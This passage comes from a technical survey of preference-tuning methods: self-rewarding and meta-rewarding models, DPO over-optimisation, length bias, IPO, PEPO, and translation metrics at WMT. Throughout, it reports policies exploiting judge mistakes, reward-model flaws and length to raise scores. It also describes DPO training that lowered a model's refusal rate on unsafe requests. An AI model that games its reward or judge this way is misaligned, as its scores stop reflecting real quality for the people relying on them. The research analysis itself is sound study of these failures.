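3. The highest-scoring response becomes "chosen" and the lowest "rejected", and DPO on these pairs produces M2.

M2 repeated the cycle to produce M3, so there were three rounds of training, of which the last two used DPO.

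| | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate on AlpacaEval 2 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings when judging | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average length of answers, in characters | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

M3's win rate was higher than those of Claude 2 (17.2%) and one version of GPT-4 (15.8%). GPT-4 was the evaluator, and the researchers used Claude 2 to help decide when to stop training. They also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written them, and the later models again did better. But no outside raters took part, and the win rate was not corrected for length, although M3's answers were more than twice as long as M1's.

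The judging results are less impressive than they look, because most of the improvement came before self-training. A version of the model trained without the judging examples agreed with people on 65.1% of pairs. Adding those examples raised agreement by nearly 14 percentage points, and the two rounds of self-training added only three more.

A later replication suggests that length can account for most of the apparent improvement. In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Mistral 7B Instruct for three rounds of DPO. The model's ordinary win rate rose steadily from 16.1% to 28.4%, while its answers grew from 1,549 to 2,871 characters. Its length-controlled win rate rose from 23.5% to 26.7% in the first round, then fell back to 24.0%.

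### Training the judge as well

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), also from Meta, identifies a weakness in the self-rewarding method. DPO trains the model only to write better responses, so nothing directly improves its judging. Once its responses are as good as its judging can make them, progress stops, or the model starts to exploit its own judging mistakes.

The proposed remedy gives the model a third role, as a "meta-judge". The model writes seven responses to each prompt and judges each one 11 times. The meta-judge then takes the response whose scores vary most, compares its judgments in pairs, and decides which judgment in each pair follows the scoring instructions better. DPO trains the model on these pairs of judgments as well as on the pairs of responses.

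The team also controlled response length when choosing pairs. If the scores for one prompt run from 2 to 5, then at the setting used in the final round, the shortest response scoring at least 3.8 becomes "chosen" and the longest scoring at most 3.2 becomes "rejected".

Four rounds of training with a meta-judge raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct on AlpacaEval 2 from 22.9% to 39.4%. The self-rewarding method with the same length control but no meta-judge reached 35.5%, which is most of the gain. On Arena-Hard, the model scored 29.1% with the meta-judge and 27.3% without it, with overlapping margins of error.

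There is little evidence that the judge became much better. After four rounds, it agreed with GPT-4's labels on 57.4% of 170 pairs, compared with 56.0% for the original model. Its agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the improvement did not last.

The meta-judge also developed biases. When two judgments gave different scores, it chose the one with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. The judge learned to give higher scores, and its average for the same set of responses rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to distinguish good responses from better ones. The meta-judge also increasingly favoured whichever judgment came first. The researchers stopped training the judge after two rounds and trained only the policy in the last two.

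### Can a model learn from its own judgments?

Self-rewarding looks circular because the same model writes and scores the answers. If it overrates a certain kind of answer, training will lead it to write more of them. Bias towards a model's own style is already a problem with separate judges, and nothing corrects it in self-rewarding.

The method is not completely circular, however, because a model may recognise a good answer more reliably than it produces one, and averaging several scores removes some of the noise. Training can then make the model's better answers more common without teaching it anything new. Yuan and colleagues interpret their results this way, since the gains were smallest in mathematics and reasoning. But the training only works if the model's judgments are better than chance.

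Zhou and colleagues found that a self-rewarding model's two ways of ranking responses may disagree. After DPO, the model can answer a judging prompt, or a developer can compute its implicit reward. In a self-rewarding Mistral 7B, the two methods disagreed on about half of all pairs, as often as would be expected by chance. They disagreed almost as often on pairs from the latest round of training, where the implicit reward should mostly match the labels, so the newly trained judge was contradicting about half of the labels its previous version had assigned. On a standard benchmark for reward models, the judge was right only about 50% of the time.

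To fix this, they penalise disagreement between the two rankings during training and apply DPO only to pairs on which the rankings agree. Over three rounds, this raised Mistral 7B's length-controlled win rate from 10.8% to 24.9%. Ordinary self-rewarding left it at 10.7%, and training with a strong external reward model raised it to 15.9%. On the benchmark, labels on which the two rankings agreed were more accurate than either ranking alone.

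The two rankings can still contain the same mistake, as can the verdicts of a panel of judges. All the tests of the finished models were automatic, so they do not show whether people would prefer the models' outputs.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* that repeated rounds of self-rewarding make a model settle on stable answers even from a poor start. However, their model's reward for a response is the log of the probability it already gives that response, not a judgement it makes when prompted.

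By the formula for the best policy under RLHF, with β = 1, this reward makes each round square the probability of every response and rescale the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. The first answer rises to 66% after one round, 87% after two and 98% after three, whether or not it is correct. The process helps if the model's most likely answer is usually right, as it may be on easy questions, but otherwise it makes the model more confident in its mistakes.

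The theorem limits how often the final model is still unsure, meaning that it gives its own likeliest response a probability of no more than 1 − δ. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the share of such prompts is at most

(1 / (γδ√n)) · [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ].

Here n is the number of pairs per round and T is the number of rounds. κ₀ measures the starting model's uncertainty as the average of 1/p, where p is the probability of its most likely response. The term with κ₀ shrinks exponentially as T grows, and in this sense the method overcomes a poor start. Fu and colleagues accept that the early rounds are "not aimed at fitting an external true preference".

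The proof assumes that the set of models considered includes the ideal policy for each round. It also assumes that the most likely response always leads the second most likely by at least a margin γ and always has a probability of at least c. The bound depends heavily on c. Because this minimum also applies to the starting model, 1/√c is never smaller than √κ₀, so the part of the bound that disappears was never larger than the part that remains. c is also tiny for long texts. If a model gives its most likely token a probability of 80% at each of forty steps, the whole sequence has a probability of about 1 in 7,500, and the bound is weak unless every round has a great many pairs.

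## Over-optimisation measured in DPO: the Pythia summarisation study (2024)

Evaluating a policy at many points during training would show where more training stops helping, but using human evaluators each time is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of people. In 2024, a study of summarisation models found much the same pattern of over-optimisation in DPO, which has no separate reward model.

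### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as their gold-standard judge. It scored pairs of responses, and the researchers labelled the higher-scoring response in each pair "chosen". They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these pairs, then used PPO to train policies against the smaller models. The scores from the smaller models kept rising, while the gold-standard score rose at first and then fell.

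With a larger reward model, the gold-standard score peaked later and higher. A single pass over four times as many pairs also gave a much better result, but four passes over the original pairs were no better than one. Policy size made little difference to when the score began to fall, with policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaking at almost the same KL divergence.

The usual penalty for drift did not help much either. At a given KL divergence, the gold-standard score was about the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings. They also point out that real labels can differ from what people want, a further source of over-optimisation that their experiment does not include.

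### Looking for the same pattern in DPO

In RLHF, the policy can generate responses that the reward model overrates, and training then makes those responses more common. Offline DPO never scores new responses, so it is not obvious what the policy could exploit.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether DPO over-optimises. They used three models from Pythia, a family of open language models, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each model with supervised fine-tuning on Reddit summaries, then with a single pass over 92,000 preference pairs from the OpenAI summarisation data.

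The study compared DPO with two related methods, identity preference optimisation (IPO) and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC). All three train on the gap x between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses.

| Method | Loss for one pair | Effect on the gap x |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(x) | Widens it without limit, but more and more weakly |
| IPO | (x − 1)² | Brings it to 1, from above or below |
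| SLiC | max(0, 1 − x) | Widens it to 1, then has no effect |

The researchers tried seven values of β for each method and model size, 63 combinations in all. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the policies' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the dataset's own summaries, shown in random order.

For all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Policies with a small β often did best within the first quarter of the pass, after at most 23,000 pairs, and then got worse as they drifted further. Memorising repeated pairs can't explain this decline, because the policies had not yet seen any pair twice, though it may have contributed to offline DPO's late drop in the online feedback experiments.

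Over-optimisation was worst in the smallest models. At the same settings, they drifted much further from the reference model than the larger models did, and their performance began to decline almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter models were less affected, and with IPO they showed little or no over-optimisation.

Gao and colleagues had found that policy size hardly mattered, but they kept the reward model fixed when they changed the policy. In DPO the policy also provides the implicit reward, so a larger policy means a larger reward model. The two results are therefore compatible.

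People labelled the training pairs and GPT-4 only evaluated the results, so the policies' decline did not come from learning to exploit a judge model. Over-optimisation can evidently occur even when people label the training data.

No people rated the summaries, and human ratings might have shown a smaller decline than GPT-4's did. This seems unlikely, because DPO tends to make summaries longer and GPT-4's preference for length would hide a decline rather than create one. With 256 posts, each win rate has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so the exact position of any one peak is uncertain. The evidence for the overall pattern is stronger because it recurred across many runs. The pattern also appeared with DPO and SLiC in a different model, Gemma 2 2B, trained on Anthropic's dialogue data.

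The usual training statistics did not predict the decline. For DPO and SLiC, a policy's win rate had little or no relation to its loss or to how often its implicit reward ranked pairs correctly. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. The relation disappeared among models of the same size.

### The shape of the decline

Gao and colleagues found that a simple formula described how the gold-standard score changed during reinforcement learning:

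R(d) = d(a − b log d).

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, R is the improvement over the starting policy, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. Roughly, a sets how fast quality improves early on, and b sets how fast the training signal becomes less useful as the policy moves away from its starting point. Larger reward models had a smaller b, while a stayed about the same.

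The curve peaks where its slope is zero. The derivative is

R′(d) = a − b log d − b,

and setting it to zero gives log d = a/b − 1, so the peak is at

d = exp(a/b − 1).

With a = 3 and b = 1, the peak is at d = e², or about 7.4, which is a KL divergence of about 55.

| d | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7.4 | 12 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 1 | 4 | 16 | 55 | 144 | 400 |
| R(d) | 3.0 | 4.6 | 6.5 | 7.4 | 6.2 | 0.1 |

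The policy reaches 87% of its maximum improvement by a KL divergence of 16, and has lost nearly all of that improvement by 400. The peak's position is very sensitive to the constants. Raising b from 1 to 1.2 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 55 to 20.

Rafailov and colleagues fitted the same formula to their policies, using GPT-4 win rates in place of the gold-standard score. Its error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the results are stronger evidence that win rates rise and then fall than that this particular formula is right. The formula also can't be right very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

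It does suggest one reason why fresh labels help. Suppose a developer covers the distance d in k equal rounds and trains a new reward model before each one. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the total improvement is

k · (d/k) · (a − b log(d/k)) = d(a − b log d + b log k).

The extra term, b·d·log k, grows with the number of rounds. Gao and colleagues derived this for reinforcement learning but did not test it, and they expect it to fail if the rounds are too short. The derivation is consistent with the advantage of online DPO over offline DPO.

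### Responses that no pair contains

As the earlier example with three responses showed, the DPO loss does not directly control how much probability goes to responses outside the pairs.

Disagreement between labellers makes this worse. Suppose one labeller prefers response A to B, another prefers B to A, and the reference model gives both responses the same probability. The loss is then lowest whenever the policy also gives A and B equal probability, even if it gives almost all its probability to a third response, C, that appears in no pair.

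To see whether this happens in practice, Rafailov and colleagues used an artificial task with only 27 possible sequences, so that they could track the probability of every one. They trained a small neural network on three example sequences and then on a single preference pair. Under DPO, IPO and SLiC alike, a large share of the probability often moved to a few sequences outside the training data. Repeating the DPO run gave noticeably different results, as one would expect if the loss does not determine a single outcome. One preference pair is an extreme case, but the experiment shows that the problem is not specific to language.

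DPO can over-optimise its implicit reward. The policy fits this reward to a limited set of preference pairs, and the same parameter changes also alter the probabilities of responses that nobody has compared.

*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) similarly attributes over-optimisation to the way offline methods limit the policy's drift using only old responses. It proposes importance sampling, which weights each old response according to how likely the current policy is to write it. This assumes that the dataset still contains some responses the policy might write.

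### Growing length

Length is one of the easiest features for a policy to exploit. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) measured it in the same Reddit data and in Anthropic's dialogues, both with human labels. The chosen summaries averaged 37.9 tokens and the rejected ones 35.2. In the dialogues, the chosen responses averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7. After DPO, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model wrote responses about twice as long as those in the data, and a smaller β made them even longer.

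A difference of less than three tokens had therefore led to summaries far longer than almost any the labellers had compared. The labellers were a little more likely to prefer a slightly longer summary, and the policy extended that pattern to lengths where the labels provide no evidence for it.

Biased labels may not be the only cause. In *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, Lu, Li and colleagues argue that the DPO loss itself depends on length. The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so a longer response has more terms that training can change.

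Park and colleagues correct for length inside the loss. They subtract α points of reward for every token and repeat the DPO derivation, which gives

loss = −log σ( x + α(|y_c| − |y_r|) ),

where x is again the implicit reward gap and |y| is the number of tokens in a response. If the chosen response is longer, its length already accounts for part of the label, and the pair has less influence on the policy. For example, with α = 0.05 and a chosen response ten tokens longer than the rejected one, the pair's starting weight falls from 0.5 to 0.38. If the chosen response is ten tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.62.

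The correction kept the average response length much closer to that of the SFT model. GPT-4's win rates changed little at a given β, even though GPT-4 favours longer responses. Raising β also shortens responses, but at the same average length the corrected policies had win rates up to 15 percentage points higher on summaries and 20 points higher on dialogue. The correction assumes that every extra token should carry the same penalty, whatever the prompt. This assumption is reasonable for summaries of Reddit posts, but less so for a chatbot that has to answer both trivia questions and requests for essays.

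*Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* instead trains models to separate preferences about content from requirements about length. Its Rc-DPO method does this with additional training data and also aims to make the policy better at following instructions such as word limits.

Correcting for length did not stop over-optimisation in the Pythia study. When Rafailov and colleagues added Park's correction to the 2.8-billion-parameter model, its win rate still rose and then fell, possibly more sharply than before. The policy presumably had other features to exploit. Length alone also predicted much more of the implicit reward of new summaries in the smallest model than in the larger ones. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model with limited capacity relies more on simple features, which would help explain why small models over-optimise so quickly.

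### When both responses become less likely

In the comparison of online and offline training, the offline policies fitted their preference pairs partly by making the chosen responses less likely. The pair worked through earlier can show how this could happen in DPO if we suppose that training moves the policy in a different direction.

| | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −40 | −38 |
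| Policy after training | −44 | −52 |
| Log-ratio | −4 | −14 |
| Implicit reward at β = 0.1 | −0.4 | −1.4 |

The reward gap is 1, so the loss is −log σ(1), or about 0.313. In the earlier example the loss was 0.371, and the policy had made the chosen response about 20 times more likely. Here the loss is lower even though the chosen response has become about 55 times less likely, because the rejected response has become more than a million times less likely.

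This is common in real training. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the average log-probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected responses fall over a whole test set. Some decline is to be expected, as Rafailov and colleagues explain. Developers usually fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses, so it already gives them high probabilities. The average log-ratio of the chosen responses is then roughly

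−KL(π_ref ‖ π),

which starts at zero and becomes negative as soon as the policy moves away from the reference model. In the Pythia runs, win rates first rose as the chosen responses became less likely, and fell only after the decline had gone further. Falling likelihoods are therefore not a fault in themselves.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the decline in the chosen response's probability "likelihood displacement". It is benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. They used DPO to train models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1%, and "Yes" was among the answers that gained most. In a similar test, they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", and the probabilities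 of "No" and "Never" rose.

These reversals occurred when the chosen and rejected answers had similar meanings. DPO moves the policy in the direction of the chosen answer minus the rejected one. If the two answers share most of their meaning, the shared part largely cancels out, and the remainder may point towards an unrelated or opposite answer.

The same thing can happen with full-length responses. Razin and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on preference pairs meant to make it refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. To find the pairs responsible, they defined a similarity score,

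h_c · h_r − h_c · h_c,

where h_c and h_r are the sums of the network's internal representations over the tokens of the chosen and rejected responses. Removing the pairs with the highest scores prevented the drop in refusals. It worked better than adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss, a common remedy that directly raises the probability of the chosen response. Filtering assumes that the developer can spare the data, and the scores depend on the model, so each new model needs its own.

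*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (September 2026) compares offline DPO with GRPO, an online reinforcement learning method, on outputs that must follow a strict format. The DPO model often broke the format on unfamiliar requests, and the paper suggests falling likelihoods as the probable cause. The GRPO model followed the format every time, even with no penalty for drift. It was trained on its own outputs and lost reward whenever one had the wrong format, so the training signal directly reflected these mistakes.

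### Why β may fail to restrain the policy

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, identify another weakness in DPO, which concerns labels that all agree. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, if A beats B with probability p, the gap between their rewards is

log(p / (1 − p)).

The gap is 1.4 when p is 80% and 4.6 when p is 99%, and it grows without limit as p approaches 100%. If a judge always gives the same verdict on a pair, no finite gap is large enough, so DPO can keep reducing the loss by making the rejected response less and less likely. A larger β slows this but does not stop it, because an infinite gap divided by β is still infinite.

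Most datasets have one label per pair, so every preference looks unanimous even if only 80% of people share it. Asking a judge model again may not help, since it will return the same verdict each time if it runs without randomness. In RLHF, the reward model usually fits such labels imperfectly, which keeps the gap between the two responses' rewards finite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that DPO loses this accidental regularisation by removing the reward model.

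They designed IPO to restore it. IPO gives the difference between the two log-ratios a fixed target of 1/(2β):

loss = ( log [π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x)] − log [π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x)] − 1/(2β) )².

At β = 0.1 the target is 5. The policy in the last example has a difference of 10, so IPO would reduce it toward 5.

Suppose there are only two responses, the reference model gives each a probability of 50%, and every label favours the first. DPO eventually gives the first response a probability of 100%, whatever the value of β. IPO stops at 62% when β = 1 and at 99.3% when β = 0.1. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested the methods only on small problems like this one, with no language models.

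In the Pythia study, IPO policies usually drifted less than DPO policies at the same β and were less prone to over-optimisation, although the study's version of the IPO loss has a target of 1/β, twice the original. Like IPO, SLiC stops widening the reward gap once it reaches a fixed value, but it over-optimised about as much as DPO, so an unlimited reward gap can't be the whole explanation. IPO may do better because it also pulls the gap back when it grows too large.

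IPO sets the same target gap for every pair, whether the chosen response is far better or only slightly better. The target may also be too small to reverse the reference model's preference. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that if the reference model favours the rejected response by more than 1/(2β) in log-probability, a policy with zero IPO loss still favours it. At β = 0.1 the target is 5, so if the reference model favours the rejected response by 8, a policy with zero loss would still favour it by 3.

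IPO also controls only the gap between the two responses, so both can still become less likely. In Razin and colleagues' one-word tests, IPO had much the same problem as DPO.

### Soft labels and early stopping

Soft labels like those in the RLAIF study would also keep DPO's reward gap finite. If q is the probability that the chosen response is better, the loss is lowest when the reward gap x is log(q / (1 − q)), which is about 2.2 for q = 90%. Dividing by β gives a difference in log-ratios of 22 at β = 0.1 and 2.2 at β = 1, so β restrains the policy again. At β = 0.1 the restraint is still much looser than IPO's, which has a target of 5.

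This assumes that q is about right. A developer can take q from a judge model's probabilities, but these tend to be too extreme when the judge writes out its reasoning. A developer could instead treat every label as 90% reliable, which assumes that mistakes are equally likely on easy and hard pairs. Soft labels also don't correct a consistent bias, such as a preference for longer outputs.

Early stopping is simpler, but the developer needs to know when to stop. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, found that stopping DPO at the lowest loss on held-out pairs did not select the best version of the policy. A fixed schedule is also unreliable, because the best stopping point varies. In their experiments with larger and newer models, DPO's win rates rose for the first few passes over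 the data before falling, whereas many of the Pythia policies peaked within a quarter of one pass.

The developer therefore has to generate responses at several points in training and have a person or another model evaluate them. Early stopping relies on this evaluator not sharing the biases of the judge that labelled the pairs.

### A method with a guarantee

Barla and colleagues propose PEPO, a method with a mathematical guarantee against over-optimisation. It divides the preference pairs into separate subsets and trains one policy on each with a slightly more cautious version of the DPO loss. It then combines the policies by taking the lowest probability that any of them gives to each response and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

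For example, leaving out a correction for each prompt, two policies might give three responses these probabilities:

| | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Second policy | 60% | 38% | 2% |
| Lowest | 60% | 10% | 2% |
| Combined policy | 83% | 14% | 3% |

The first policy gives C a high probability, perhaps because its subset contained little information about C. The second policy does not, so C almost disappears from the combined policy, where a fault remains only if every policy has it.

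The guarantee compares PEPO with any other policy the developer might have wanted. Ignoring logarithmic factors and a few smaller terms, PEPO falls short of that policy by at most

√( C · e^R · X · A² / N ).

N is the number of preference pairs, X the number of possible prompts, A the number of possible responses, and R the largest possible reward. C measures how well the data covers the responses that the other policy tends to write. Comparable guarantees for DPO require the data to cover the responses of every possible policy, including bad ones.

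The proof assumes that prompts and responses are finite in number, that rewards have an upper limit and that labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Texts with a maximum length are finite in number, but there are about 10^188 possible texts of forty tokens, and the bound grows in proportion to that number, so the guarantee is useless for them. The theorem would also require more than 3,000 separate policies, while the experiments used two or three.

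The evidence that PEPO works in practice therefore comes from those experiments. When PEPO combined enough policies, its win rates rose and then levelled off, while DPO's fell. The table shows win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2, each at the method's best point in training. χ²PO is a DPO variant with a stronger penalty for drift, and the last column shows DPO with an added supervised fine-tuning term.

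| Starting model | PEPO | χ²PO | DPO with SFT term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

The two rival methods also have guarantees, but these depend on knowing how likely the model that wrote the responses was to produce them. Developers often don't know these probabilities. For example, some responses in UltraFeedback, which the experiments used, came from GPT-4. PEPO does not need these probabilities, but it has to run several policies to generate each response. It also doesn't produce a single model that a developer could train further, so it suits only the last stage of training.

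PEPO's guarantee also applies to whatever reward lies behind the labels, so if a judge model supplied them, the guarantee concerns the judge's preferences. A bias throughout the judge's labels will appear in every subset of the data, so every policy will learn it and combining the policies will not remove it.

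## Machine translation: tuning on automatic quality scores

Machine translation systems receive new professional human ratings every year, which most of the experiments so far lacked. The ratings come from a contest run by the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), whose organisers score the entries automatically and then have people rate the leading ones. Some entrants train their systems on the same kinds of automatic scores, so comparing the automatic and human rankings helps show whether readers notice the gains in score.

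### Metrics that learn from human ratings

Translation researchers call their automatic judges metrics. Two well-known families, COMET and MetricX, are neural networks trained to predict the ratings people gave to translations in earlier WMT contests. Many versions compute a single score from the source text, the translation and a human reference translation. Others, such as CometKiwi, need no reference, so developers can use them on any text. Scoring without a reference is called quality estimation.

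The ratings take several forms. In direct assessment, a rater scores a translation from 0 to 100. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators mark each error with a category and a severity, from which a formula calculates a score. COMET was trained mainly on direct assessments, while MetricX and XCOMET, a newer relative of COMET, were trained on both direct assessments and MQM ratings. For most languages, WMT now uses Error Span Annotation, in which raters mark minor and major errors before giving a score from 0 to 100.

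A learned metric is therefore closer to a reward model than to a prompted judge, and it is as hard to adjust as a reward model. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. Systems asked for Egyptian Arabic often write Modern Standard Arabic instead, and quality estimation metrics would probably miss the mistake because they usually aren't given the target language. GEMBA, which prompts a general language model to judge translations, can name the target language in the prompt.

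Learned metrics also struggle to tell good translations apart, which is what labelling preference pairs requires. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, tested learned metrics and GPT-5.4 against human scores. They used about 200 English texts for each target language, Chinese and Russian, with eight translations of each text from WMT25 systems. The best learned metric ordered roughly 53% of pairs the same way as the human scores for Chinese and 54% for Russian. For Russian, GPT-5.4 picked the top-rated of the eight translations 36% of the time and no learned metric did so more than 18% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The human scores were also noisy. Different raters' scores correlated at only 0.23 for Chinese and 0.36 for Russian, so even a perfect judge would often have disagreed with them.

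Whole systems are easier to rank than single translations. Tencent's *Hy-MT3* (2026) reproduces results from WMT's 2026 test of metrics. The two columns use different measures of agreement with human judgements, and a perfect score is 1 in both.

| Evaluator | Single translations | Whole systems |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, prompted | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| COMET22 | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF (overlap of characters with a reference) | 0.601 | 0.890 |
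| XCOMET-XXL | 0.540 | 0.822 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | 0.510 | 0.884 |
| CometKiwi22 | 0.426 | 0.724 |

The prompted Gemini model did much better than the learned metrics, but the older Llama model did worse than COMET22 on single translations. A prompted judge therefore improves on learned metrics only if the underlying model is good enough.

### From scores to pairs

In *Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) make preference pairs from their policy's own translations. The policy, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, writes eight translations of each text, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores each one from 0 to 100. They pair the best translation with the worst, the second best with the second worst, and so on. Scores of 95, 92, 90, 88, 84, 80, 72 and 60 would give the pairs 95 and 60, 92 and 72, 90 and 80, and 88 and 84. The policy trains on these pairs and then writes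 the next eight translations, so the data is on-policy.

Unlike standard DPO, the method also uses the size of the difference between the scores. Its loss for one pair is

−w log σ(x − m),

where x is the implicit reward gap, w is a weight for the pair and m is a margin proportional to the difference in scores. Suppose m is simply that difference divided by 100. The pair with scores of 95 and 60 then has a margin of 0.35, and its pull on the policy starts at 0.59 instead of DPO's 0.5. The pair with scores of 88 and 84 starts at 0.51.

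The team gave the system, Lumen, a further round of training to follow instructions better, then evaluated it on the WMT26 texts. It scored 4.71 out of 5 for translation quality, against 4.77 for GPT-5.5 and 4.70 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro was again the judge, and human evaluation results were not yet available, so the comparison probably favours Lumen.

Direct Quality Optimization is a variant of DPO in which a quality estimation model stands in for human preferences. A study in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* found that it improved translation according to both automatic metrics and human evaluation. The model improved in all its languages even when the researchers trained it on only some of them, so it must have learned something that was not specific to one language.

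A metric that needs a reference can also rank a model's samples when no human translation exists, by treating the other samples as references. This is the idea behind minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding. With N samples, the score of translation y_i is

score(y_i) = [1 / (N − 1)] · Σ u(y_i, y_j), summed over all j ≠ i,

where u(y_i, y_j) is the metric's score for y_i with y_j as the reference. Suppose the metric gives 0.9 for A and B, 0.7 for B and C, and 0.6 for A and C, whichever of the two is the reference. The averages are 0.75 for A, 0.80 for B and 0.65 for C, so MBR picks B, the translation most similar to the others. This tends to remove errors that appear in only one sample. It keeps errors that most of the samples share, however, and it may reject an unusual wording that a reader would prefer.

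MBR decoding is slow because 16 samples need 240 metric scores. *Direct Preference Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2023) moves this work into training by using MBR to rank the model's samples and DPO to train the model on pairs from the ranking. In a single pass, the trained model produced translations about as good as the original model's with MBR decoding.

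### Contrastive Preference Optimization

In *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2024), Xu and colleagues designed CPO, a preference method specifically for translation. *InPars+* (2025) explains that CPO is meant to overcome the limits of supervised fine-tuning on human reference translations, whose mistakes the model never learns to reject.

For each source text, CPO compares the human reference, a translation from a stronger model such as GPT-4, and one from the model being trained. A reference-free metric ranks the three. The best becomes the preferred output and the worst becomes the rejected one, which may be the human translation. Rejecting a human translation is reasonable, since raters at WMT25 placed human translations in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs.

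CPO replaces DPO's reference model with a uniform one, which gives every translation the same probability. The reference terms then cancel, leaving

−log σ( β log π(y_c|x) − β log π(y_r|x) ).

The full loss adds a supervised fine-tuning term, −log π(y_c|x).

CPO behaves differently from DPO when the model starts out favouring the rejected response. In the pair worked through earlier, the rejected response started 2 ahead in log-probability. DPO's loss does not include this initial lead, so it starts at 0.693, but at β = 0.1 the preference part of CPO's loss starts at −log σ(−0.2), or 0.798. After the small change that halved the lead and lowered DPO's loss to 0.644, CPO's would still be 0.744. Under CPO, a pair's weight in the gradient stays above 0.5 until the model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one.

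CPO also saves memory, because training needs only one model, but its loss does not measure drift from the starting point. The supervised term partly makes up for this and also discourages the policy from making both translations less likely. Comparing total log-probabilities puts longer texts at a disadvantage, but this matters less in translation, where two versions of the same text usually have similar lengths.

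### The automatic and human rankings of 2025

At least 13 of the 36 teams at WMT25 used CPO, DPO or another form of preference tuning. For most languages, the automatic ranking combined five metrics: MetricX, XCOMET, CometKiwi, and two versions of GEMBA, one with GPT-4.1 as the judge and one with Command A. The organisers put the metrics on a common scale, averaged them, and converted the averages so that the best of N systems ranked 1 and the worst ranked N.

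Shy-hunyuan-MT, a model with 7 billion parameters, ranked first on automatic quality scores in 15 of the 16 language pairs that people also rated. The human raters placed Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro first or tied for first in 14 of the 16. The table shows some of the results for translation from English.

| Target language | Automatic rank, Shy-hunyuan-MT | Automatic rank, Gemini | Human score, Shy-hunyuan-MT | Human score, Gemini |
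|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.0 | 4.0 | 88.2 | 83.8 |
| Italian | 1.0 | 4.4 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| Russian | 1.0 | 4.4 | 80.2 | 83.4 |
| Japanese | 1.0 | 2.5 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| Icelandic | 1.0 | 1.8 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 1.0 | 5.8 | 3.2 | 60.6 |

The Arabic result is probably due more to dialect than to training on metrics. Three other systems with automatic ranks of 3.5 or better also scored below 4 out of 100 on Arabic, as one would expect if they had all written Modern Standard Arabic.

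The gap was usually much smaller. In the 11 language pairs that people scored from 0 to 100, excluding Egyptian Arabic and two low-resource languages, Bhojpuri and Maasai, Shy-hunyuan-MT trailed Gemini by a median of two points. The metrics overrated it, but it was still the best system in 10 language pairs among open models with at most 20 billion parameters.

Kocmi and colleagues suggest that the system's training signal may explain the discrepancy. Its developers used GRPO, an online reinforcement learning method, with rewards from XCOMET-XXL and from GEMBA with DeepSeek V3 as the judge. The case is therefore not a direct test of DPO, although the same metrics can label DPO pairs. The cause remains uncertain because nobody rated a version of the system trained without those rewards.

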